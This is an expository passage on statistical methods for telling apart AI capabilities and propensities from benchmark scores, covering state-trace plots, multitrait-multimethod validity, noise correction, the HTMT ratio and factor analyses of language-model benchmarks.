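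The update roughly halved the odds of success on both tests. The odds of fixing a bug fell from 1:1 to about 1:2, and the odds of finding one fell from 49:1 to 24:1. The drops differed so much in percentage points because the finding score was close to 100%, where even a large change in odds changes the percentage very little.

A difference between an update's effects on two tasks is "removable" if rescaling the scores without changing their order can make it disappear. Neither percentages nor odds are automatically the right scale for a capability, so a removable difference is weak evidence that the update acted on one ability and not the other. If the update had raised finding from 60% to 70% and lowered fixing from 50% to 40%, the difference would not be removable, because any rescaling that kept the scores in order would still show a rise in one and a fall in the other.

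### Plotting one test against the other

A state-trace plot avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the order of the scores. Each model is a point, with its score on one test on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. Donald Bamber introduced the method in 1979, and Ben Newell and John Dunn later recommended it to psychologists who used dissociations to argue for separate mental systems.

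For example, suppose a developer trains a small, a medium and a large model on general data, and another three of the same sizes with additional practice in reviewing code. The table gives their scores for finding bugs and two possible sets of scores for fixing them.

| Model | Finding | Fixing, scenario 1 | Fixing, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, general | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Small, with practice | 40 | 25 | 10 |
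| Medium, general | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Medium, with practice | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| Large, general | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Large, with practice | 80 | 80 | 45 |

In scenario 1, the six points form a single rising curve that gets steeper to the right. The practice raises the finding score by 10 at every size, but it raises the fixing score by 5 in the small model and 20 in the large one. One variable, such as overall debugging skill, is enough to explain all six points, including the uneven gains in fixing, because the practice moves each model along the same curve as an increase in size would.

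In scenario 2, the general models form one rising curve and the models with practice form another, below and to the right. No single rising curve passes through all six points, because the small model with practice finds more bugs than the small general model but fixes fewer. A single falling curve doesn't either, because the larger general models do better on both tests. This is a reversed association, so at least two things must vary among the models.

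The method can detect a second variable only if the groups' scores overlap. If every model with practice had beaten every general model on both tests, and scores had risen with size in each group, the points would have formed one rising curve no matter how the practice worked.

Real scores are noisy, so points seldom fall in order even if only one variable is at work. With 100 tasks in each test, the gap between finding 30 bugs and finding 40 is about 1.5 standard errors, so noise could easily put the two models in the wrong order. With 1,000 tasks and the same percentages, the gap would be about 4.7 standard errors. Later statistical tests assess all the points together. They find the closest set of scores that has the same order on both tests, then simulate how often noise alone would produce a mismatch as large as the observed one. If the mismatch is not significant, one variable may be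 enough to explain the scores, but the data may also be too noisy to reveal a second.

Averaging can produce a point off the curve even without noise. In scenario 1, the average of the small general model and the large model with practice is 55 for finding and 50 for fixing. The medium model with practice scores 60 and 45, so it is better than this average at finding and worse at fixing, even though all the individual models lie on one curve. A plot of each company's average scores across its products could mislead in the same way.

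The psychologist F. Gregory Ashby objects to using state-trace plots to count mental systems. The plots can show whether more than one variable is changing, but the number of variables need not match the number of systems. Two separate systems can produce a single curve if the same cause improves both. In scenario 1, the models could have one skill for finding bugs and another for fixing them, both of which improve with size and practice. A single system can also produce two curves if two of its settings vary. The plots are still useful, but Ashby's objection limits what each result can show about capabilities.

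### When the second variable is not a capability

The second variable behind two curves may be skill at something the test format happens to require, such as using a file-editing tool, or it may be the model's caution. Suppose a model gives each file it reads a suspicion score, which is higher when the file seems more likely to contain a bug. Scores for clean files follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for files with bugs follow the same curve, but with an average of 2. The model flags a file if its score exceeds some threshold.

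Two copies of this model, one eager and one cautious, use different thresholds. The eager copy flags every file with a suspicion above 0.5. It catches 93% of the files with bugs but correctly passes only 69% of the clean ones. The cautious copy flags only files above 1.5, so it catches 69% of the files with bugs and passes 93% of the clean ones. A third model is better at telling the files apart, with an average suspicion of 4 for files with bugs. With a threshold of 2, it classifies about 98% of each kind correctly.

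The third model beats the eager copy on both tests, while the eager and cautious copies each beat the other on one. Together the three models form a reversed association, which means that no single curve that only rises or only falls fits them all. But they differ in only one capability, the ability to tell files with bugs from clean ones. They also differ in a propensity, how readily they raise an alarm. Researchers could separate the capability from the propensity by showing each model a file with a bug and a clean one, and asking which has the bug. If the models always picked the file they found more suspicious, the eager and cautious copies would both be right about 92% of the time.

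## Convergent and discriminant validity

As the eager and cautious copies show, a gap between two scores can come from the tests rather than the abilities. One way to check is to measure each ability with more than one kind of test. If two very different tests of persuasion rank models in nearly the same order, they have convergent validity, which is evidence that both measure persuasion. They also need discriminant validity, which here means that they do not also measure resistance to persuasion.

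### Several abilities, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed checking both kinds of validity in one table. They argued that every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method, such as the answer format or the choice of grader. Two tests can correlate because of either. Separating the two influences takes at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

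Suppose researchers use two methods to measure both persuasion and resistance to persuasion in many models. One is a game in which models try to win money from one another. The other is an AI judge that rates how the models argue in debates. The table gives invented correlations between the four sets of scores, with each set's reliability in parentheses.

| | Persuasion, game | Resistance, game | Persuasion, judge | Resistance, judge |
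|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, game | (0.9) | | | |
| Resistance, game | 0.5 | (0.9) | | |
| Persuasion, judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.9) | |
| Resistance, judge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.9) |

Campbell and Fiske would make these comparisons:

- Measures of the same ability by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.6, which is the evidence of convergent validity.
- That 0.6 should exceed the correlation between different abilities measured by different methods, which is 0.2. This may seem too obvious to mention, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it.
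- It should also exceed the correlation between different abilities measured by the same method. That is 0.5, so the tests pass narrowly.
- With three or more abilities, the pattern of correlations among them should look similar whichever methods produced it.

Persuasion and resistance correlate at 0.5 when measured by the same method but at only 0.2 when measured by different methods. The extra 0.3 is a method effect, which comes from sharing a test format or a grader. If the two methods have nothing in common, 60% of the variation in each score comes from the ability, 30% from the method and 10% from noise. The abilities then correlate at 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Researchers who had only the game would have seen a correlation of 0.5, and correcting it for noise would have raised it to 0.56, even further from 0.33. The correction doesn't remove the method effect, which recurs each time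 the test is repeated and so counts toward reliability.

Sakhawat and Sadab's tournament provides just one entry in such a table, the correlation between persuading and resisting in the same game.

Method effects can be very large. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1937 experiment on rats, which measured hunger and thirst by how much the animals ran in an activity wheel and by how they behaved in an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. But the two hunger measures correlated at only 0.48 and the two thirst measures at only 0.33, so the wheel scores mostly reflected how much each rat tended to run.

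An early attempt to measure social intelligence failed in a different way. Three of its subtests, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.28 on average. They correlated more strongly, at 0.33 on average, with tests of general mental alertness that used other methods, so there was no sign of a separate social ability.

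### Agreement comes first

Suppose the two measures of persuasion in the invented table had correlated at 0.1 instead of 0.6. A low correlation between persuasion and resistance would then be weak evidence that they are distinct, because by the same standard persuasion in the game would be distinct from persuasion in front of the judge. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to validate their measures of a trait before testing how it relates to other traits. This order matters for AI models because different tests of persuasion may identify different models as persuasive.

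If two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske see three possibilities: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is actually several abilities, each specific to a situation. In the third case, the question of whether "persuasion" is distinct from resistance has no single answer.

High reliability does not remove the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questions about their own behavior, 30 times each. The answers formed five scales, including caution and wordiness, all with reliabilities of at least 0.93. People then rated samples of the models' writing. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings. For caution the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious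 (0.63). A researcher who found that self-described caution was unrelated to coding skill, for example, would therefore have learned almost nothing about cautious behavior.

Agreement between two measures is also weaker evidence of validity if the measures resemble each other. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Contreras found a possible example on a scale of how responsive and engaging models are. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Language models produced both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings, so the two may share a bias. The evidence for this is weak with 25 models, and all three measures may still reflect a single trait.

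Researchers also need to decide in advance which tests should agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, where scores on the many existing tests should converge if the tests measure the same thing. Freiesleben recommends writing down the expected relations between abilities before building any test, so that the results can contradict the theory.

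Arranging measures by trait and method does not by itself show that the traits are distinct. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures of language models into three traits described as orthogonal, meaning unrelated. Its table lists a method for each measure, such as paraphrasing a prompt or translating it, but no method appears under more than one trait. The table therefore cannot show whether using the same method raises the correlation between two traits, and the claim that the traits are unrelated needs correlations to support it.

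According to Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but no study can show that a trait differs from all others. Even a full matrix can show only that a trait overlaps little with the other traits included in it.

### Correcting for noise

The correction for noise that gave 0.80 for the invented debugging tests follows from a simple model. Each observed score is a true score plus noise, and the noise in one test has nothing to do with the true scores or with the noise in the other test. The noise then adds nothing to the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores vary together, but it does spread each set out. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise, so the observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by both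 standard deviations, which gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the estimate is

0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77

The corrected correlation of 0.77 is close to some of the values at which researchers start to doubt that two measures are distinct, although the observed 0.5 may seem to favor two abilities. The corrected value depends heavily on the reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 would give only 0.59, while 0.4 and 0.6 would give 1.02, which is impossible for a correlation.

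Reliability estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rerunning a test with the same instructions misses the variation that comes from wording, so the reliability looks too high and the correction is too small. Another common method estimates reliability from how strongly a test's questions correlate with one another in a single run. Its simplest form gives too low a value when some questions measure the ability much better than others, which makes the correction too large. Rönkkö and Cho simulated this problem with 1,000 subjects and a true correlation of 0.9. The corrected correlation was 1 or more in 11% of samples when they used the simple estimate, but almost never when they used one that allowed for these differences between questions.

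The formula also fails if the noise in the two tests is correlated, for example because the same AI judge grades both and scores long answers higher. Some of the observed correlation then comes from the judge, and the correction magnifies that part too.

Contreras's results show that a corrected correlation can suggest good agreement and still be very uncertain. Self-described wordiness correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that low reliability raised the correlation to 0.71. The 95% confidence interval for the original correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and scaling it up by the same factor gives about −0.32 to 1.24, without counting the uncertainty in the reliability.

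### How low is low enough

A widely used criterion is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which Henseler and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is the average correlation between questions from different tests, divided by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each test. If questions about finding bugs correlate at 0.5 with one another, questions about fixing bugs correlate at 0.4 with one another, and the two kinds correlate at 0.35, the ratio is

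0.35 / √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.78

Researchers treat a heterotrait-monotrait (HTMT) ratio below some cutoff, usually between 0.80 and 0.95, as evidence that the measures are distinct. The ratio does not require several methods, so it cannot detect a method effect. Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is a correlation corrected for measurement error using a simple estimate of reliability, so it tends to be too high when questions differ in quality. *HTMT2* revises the ratio to reduce this bias, but the revised version works only if all the correlations between questions are positive.

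Rönkkö and Cho recommend checking the confidence interval as well as the estimate. Under their stricter rule, two measures count as distinct only if the whole interval for the corrected correlation lies below the cutoff. The corrected value of 0.77 is below every cutoff in common use. But with 50 models, the interval would run from about 0.40 to 1.05, even if the reliabilities were known exactly, so the measures would not count as distinct at any of those cutoffs. With 500 models, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.87, and the measures would count as distinct at 0.90 but not at 0.85.

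In their simulations, the stricter rule reduced false findings of distinctness but also missed real ones. With 50 subjects, a true correlation of 0.9 and a cutoff of 0.9, the estimate alone fell below the cutoff about half the time, while the whole interval did so only 2% of the time. But when the true correlation was 0.7, researchers using the interval rule would still have failed to find the measures distinct in 41% of samples.

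No correlation cutoff can replace knowledge of what the tests measure. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate above 0.99 across a population even though they are different things with different causes. They also imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45 because one is always stuck at zero. An easy and a hard test of the same coding skill could also correlate weakly, because weak models would all score near zero on the hard test and strong models would all score near 100% on the easy one.

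### Fifty-six benchmarks, fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks (standard tests) and 53 models from 31 model families. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusing dangerous requests. The researchers assigned each benchmark to a concept, based mainly on what its creators said it measures.

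The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one, so the scores could not rank models well. The other four required answers to match a reference exactly, and they ranked three models differently from an earlier study. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

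Scores on the remaining 48 benchmarks still reflect other things besides ability. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on tests with correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, so its score reflects its tendency to refuse as well as its knowledge.

Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation across models for every pair of benchmarks. The correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks, by 0.29 on average. But once summarization was left out, capability benchmarks of different concepts correlated as strongly as those of the same concept. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the capability benchmarks show convergent but not discriminant validity.

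A further analysis used answers to individual questions from the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. It assumes that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(trait − difficulty))

where the trait belongs to the model and the difficulty to the question. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They hid 20% of the answers and checked how well each version predicted them. Their measure of accuracy is the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much accuracy improved with separate traits.

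| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |

Assuming separate traits for a knowledge test and a reasoning test helps no more than assuming them for two reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks do not measure knowledge and reasoning as distinguishable concepts. This is good evidence about these benchmarks, but it does not show that the two abilities are the same. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from the scores, so large differences in general ability could hide smaller differences between knowledge and reasoning. The confidence intervals for the gains from separate traits are also very narrow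 (0.010 to 0.011 for knowledge and reasoning) because they reflect uncertainty about the questions but not about the choice of models.

The weak agreement among safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. Correlations between benchmarks of bias, of refusal and of detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Noise could have lowered these rank correlations, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for it. But noise alone would not make separate traits better at predicting hidden answers, so at least some of the disagreement is probably real. The benchmarks could disagree without being bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with one another. If bias is a similar collection, anyone claiming that it is distinct from some capability has to specify which type of bias they mean.

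### When the format matters more than the concept

Several of the bias benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias, which allows something close to Campbell and Fiske's design. On average, the correlation between scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. This closely resembles the results for the rats in the activity wheel.

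Using the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the correlation between two benchmarks depends on sharing a concept and how much on sharing a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, exact match to a reference answer and grading by an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for concept. When they compared only AI-graded benchmarks with all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.06.

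The second comparison is less convincing than it looks because AI judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The benchmarks graded by AI judges were therefore nearly the same set as those measuring refusal, so the analysis could not cleanly separate the effect of a shared grader from that of a shared concept. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. It correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, but separate traits predicted individual answers better than a single shared trait, so it was not simply another reasoning test.

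Desai and colleagues then asked whether some benchmarks are mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. To test this explanation, they subtracted BBQ's average correlation with other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like another bias test.

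The comparison sets a low bar, because the other bias benchmarks agree so little with one another. Still, the same test strongly favored keeping the label of OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusal, so the method does not relabel everything. The result matters in practice because, in the recent model releases that Desai and colleagues checked, developers who reported on bias always used BBQ accuracy, either alone or with one other bias measure.

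Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models from before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, so most of these findings do not depend on one generation of models. The exception, the result for OR-Bench, pointed the same way but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal seemed clearly distinct. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining dangerous requests, while over-refusal benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues score them, reward it for answering harmless requests that may sound dangerous. Model rankings on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate traits for the two concepts improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. The improvement was 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010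 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

But a single trade-off could produce both results. Suppose models differed only in how cautious they are. More caution would raise a model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score, so without noise the two scores would rank the models in exactly opposite orders. The formula with one shared trait could not represent this, because in it a higher trait always means a better chance of a right answer on every question. With separate traits, one can fall as the other rises. Separate traits would therefore predict much better even if only caution varied.

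The remedy is to reverse the scores on one side, so that refusing a harmless request counts as 1 and answering it as 0. More caution then raises both scores. Desai and colleagues know about this limitation, and they reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior before comparing them with capabilities. They do not report doing so for refusal or over-refusal in the main text or the appendices, and the appendices list over-refusal scores as accuracy on safe prompts. Unless they reversed one of these scores without reporting it, the gain of 0.062 could reflect either two abilities or one trade-off. Because the answers to individual questions are public, other researchers could reverse the scores and fit the formula again. If the gain fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, as for pairs within each concept, one trait would be enough to explain both scores.

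The correlation suggests that caution is not the only difference between the models. For noise alone to turn a perfect −1 into −0.42, the tests would need reliabilities of only about 0.42, which is low for benchmarks with up to 1,000 prompts. The models probably also differ in how well they can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. A model that is better at this would do better on both kinds of test, like the model that was better at recognizing files with bugs.

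A rough calculation shows how the two could combine. On a suitable scale, a model's refusal score is its skill plus its caution, and its over-refusal score is its skill minus its caution. If skill and caution vary independently, the correlation between the two scores is

(variance of skill − variance of caution) / (variance of skill + variance of caution)

If we ignore noise and treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, a correlation of −0.42 means that caution accounts for about 71% of the variance and skill for 29%. The models would then differ in caution, which is a propensity, and in skill, which is a capability, but each benchmark measures a mixture of both. On this scale, adding a model's two scores gives twice its skill, and subtracting the over-refusal score from the refusal score gives twice its caution.

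## General capability, model size and the number of factors

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on nearly all the others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for those in different categories.

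Part of the reason is that larger models, trained with more computing power, do better at most things. Release date matters too, because developers improve their data and methods every year and work on many skills at once. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Shared causes like these can hide two separate abilities. Suppose each model's score for finding bugs is its general capability plus a skill specific to finding, and its score for fixing them is its general capability plus an unrelated skill specific to fixing. If each specific skill has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is

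variance of general capability / (variance of general capability + 1)

Among models released over several years, general capability might have a variance of 9, which gives a correlation of 0.9 between finding and fixing. Among models released in the same few months, its variance might be only 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The variance specific to each skill is 1 in both groups, so the skills are equally separate in both, but this is easy to see only in the second group.

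### Factor analysis with four tests

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could have produced a table of correlations. Psychologists developed it to study people's answers to test questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes a version for AI in which models replace the people and tasks replace the questions.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations among 27 tasks for 29 models. Four of those tasks serve as an example here. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and OpenbookQA tests elementary science.

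| | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| HellaSwag | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.96 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1 |

If a single factor explained this table, any two tests would correlate at the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the product of all four loadings, so the three results should be equal. The actual results are 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92, 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.33 and 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.34. Noise is unlikely to explain so large a mismatch, because with 29 models the 95% confidence interval is 0.92 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.96, and 0.37 to 0.82 for a correlation of 0.65.

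Two factors fit much better, one for the mathematics tests and one for the other two. With the same correction for noise as before, the estimated correlation between the factors is about 0.60. This is the average correlation between tests in different groups (0.58) divided by the correlation between tests in the same group (0.96). The factors may not be abilities, however. The mathematics tests require a worked answer and the other two are multiple choice, so this difference in format (a method effect) could produce the same table.

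### Parallel analysis and its blind spot

With dozens of tests, researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep, and most start from principal components. They first rescale each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A principal component is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component uses the weights that make the sum vary most across models, and statisticians call its variance an eigenvalue.

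In the example, a weight of ½ on every test is very close to optimal. The variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of the sum of the table's 16 entries, or 3.12. The four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 78% of it. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. Weights of ½ on the mathematics tests and −½ on the others give a variance of 0.80, or another 20% of the total.

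Even unrelated scores have a first eigenvalue above 1, because the weights take advantage of chance correlations. Parallel analysis estimates how large an eigenvalue chance can produce:

1. Shuffle each test's scores among the models, which breaks any real connection between the tests.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Keep a component if its real eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones in the same position.

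In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran a parallel analysis with 10,000 shuffles for four benchmarks and 22 models. The eigenvalue cutoffs were 1.81 for the first component and 1.30 for the second. They would be slightly lower for 29 models, but the example's first eigenvalue, 3.12, would clearly pass and its second, 0.80, would fail. Parallel analysis would therefore keep only one factor, even though one factor cannot explain the example's table.

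This happens because the eigenvalues have to add up to the number of tests. If the first of four is 3.12, the second cannot exceed 0.88, however distinct the abilities are. The same problem affects Krakauer's main analysis of five benchmarks and 19 models. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, so the other four added up to only about 0.5, but the second had to reach 1.48 to count as a factor. Finding only one factor in so few tests is very weak evidence against a second ability.

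### Why the studies disagree

Burnell and colleagues carried out the first factor analysis of language models' abilities, on models released from 2020 to early 2023. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. These explained 82% of the variance but, as the researchers acknowledged, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90.

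In the published scores, the reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of one model, InstructGPT davinci. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while no other model scored above 1.04, and they account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. Most of the tests behind the language modeling factor measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Few of the other tasks are scored that way, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

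Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reached a different result with a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They tried to fit separate factors taken from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable version. Their final model had a general factor that loaded on every test and explained 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

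These results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modeling. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modeling would reproduce all three correlations. Researchers can therefore describe the same data as three related abilities or as one general ability with narrower ones beneath it.

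More recent studies have mostly found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The remaining components had up to 2.5 of the ten units of variance to share, enough for a large second factor to have appeared. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) likewise found one factor across eight tests of Danish.

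*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using more than 4,000 leaderboard entries and individual questions from six benchmarks. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure that also let the separate factors correlate fitted the existing correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign that it had fitted noise. Each separate factor belongs to only one benchmark, so it could be a distinct ability or a quirk of that benchmark's questions.

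| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor and one per benchmark |

The number of factors depends on which models and tests a study includes, so it is not a fixed property of language models. Adding much weaker models strengthens the general factor, because they do badly on everything. Adding several similar tests can create a new factor, and a study cannot find a factor for an ability that none of its tests measure. Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on visual pattern puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true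 correlation could be as high as 0.68, but a study with more of these puzzles might well find a second factor.

The effect of which models are chosen can also be mistaken for a change over time. Krakauer reports that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 77% among those from the following six months, and argues that developers had begun to specialize. That is possible, but each group had only seven models. The later models also scored higher on average, and if they were closer together in general capability, the correlations would have dropped even without specialization.

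### Is the general factor just model size?

Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods psychologists developed do not account for model size.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns subtracted the score that model size predicted on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and parallel analysis kept six factors instead of five. Size therefore explains some of the general factor,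 but most of the correlation between tasks remained.

The alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, separates size from capability in two steps:

capability = weight × log(size) + a part unrelated to size

score = loading × capability + error specific to the test

It also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow. In this model the dominant factor disappears. The three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and they seem to reflect simple counting and parsing, language intuition, and keeping track of many steps.

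Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by model size. But analyzing the rescaled scores without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. This is another sign that the factors depend heavily on choices unrelated to the models' abilities.

Kearns also left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for principal components. That difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 and were worse than the structured model's on all 19 tasks, so the capability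 estimates contain useful information beyond size.

### Holding a shared cause fixed

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models that were equal on some third variable, such as size or release date. If the two scores correlate at r, and they correlate with the third variable at a and b, the partial correlation is

(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

The product a × b is the correlation that the third variable alone would produce. The denominator adjusts for the smaller spread of scores left after removing that variable's influence.

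In the data from Burnell and colleagues, comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51. The logarithm of model size correlates at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning, so the partial correlation is

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25

Among models of equal size, the correlation between comprehension and reasoning would be about half as strong. With 29 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.57, which is too wide to conclude that the two are unrelated once size is fixed.

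The same calculation works for release date. In Krakauer's data, date accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% of the variance in scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.47 after the trend over time is removed, which implies a correlation of about 0.76 before. Across all five benchmarks, removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. The general factor is therefore partly, but not mostly, due to newer models being better at everything.

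### When the adjustment misleads

A low partial correlation does not by itself show that two abilities are separate. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.9, so they correlate at 0.9. If researchers hold that ability fixed, only noise is left, and the partial correlation is zero. If they instead hold model size fixed, and size accounts for 47% of the variation in the ability, the partial correlation is 0.83. There is only one ability in both cases, so the result depends on how well the variable held fixed measures it.

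One safeguard is to run each test twice and remove the effect of general capability from both sets of scores. If the adjusted finding scores from the two runs do not correlate with each other, they are only noise, and a low correlation with fixing would not be evidence that the two capabilities are distinct.

The adjustment is also wrong when general capability is partly made up of the abilities in question. If an index of general capability adds together three unrelated abilities, then among models with the same index, one that is better at the first ability must be worse at the other two combined. The partial correlation between any two of the abilities is −0.5, which wrongly suggests a trade-off between them.

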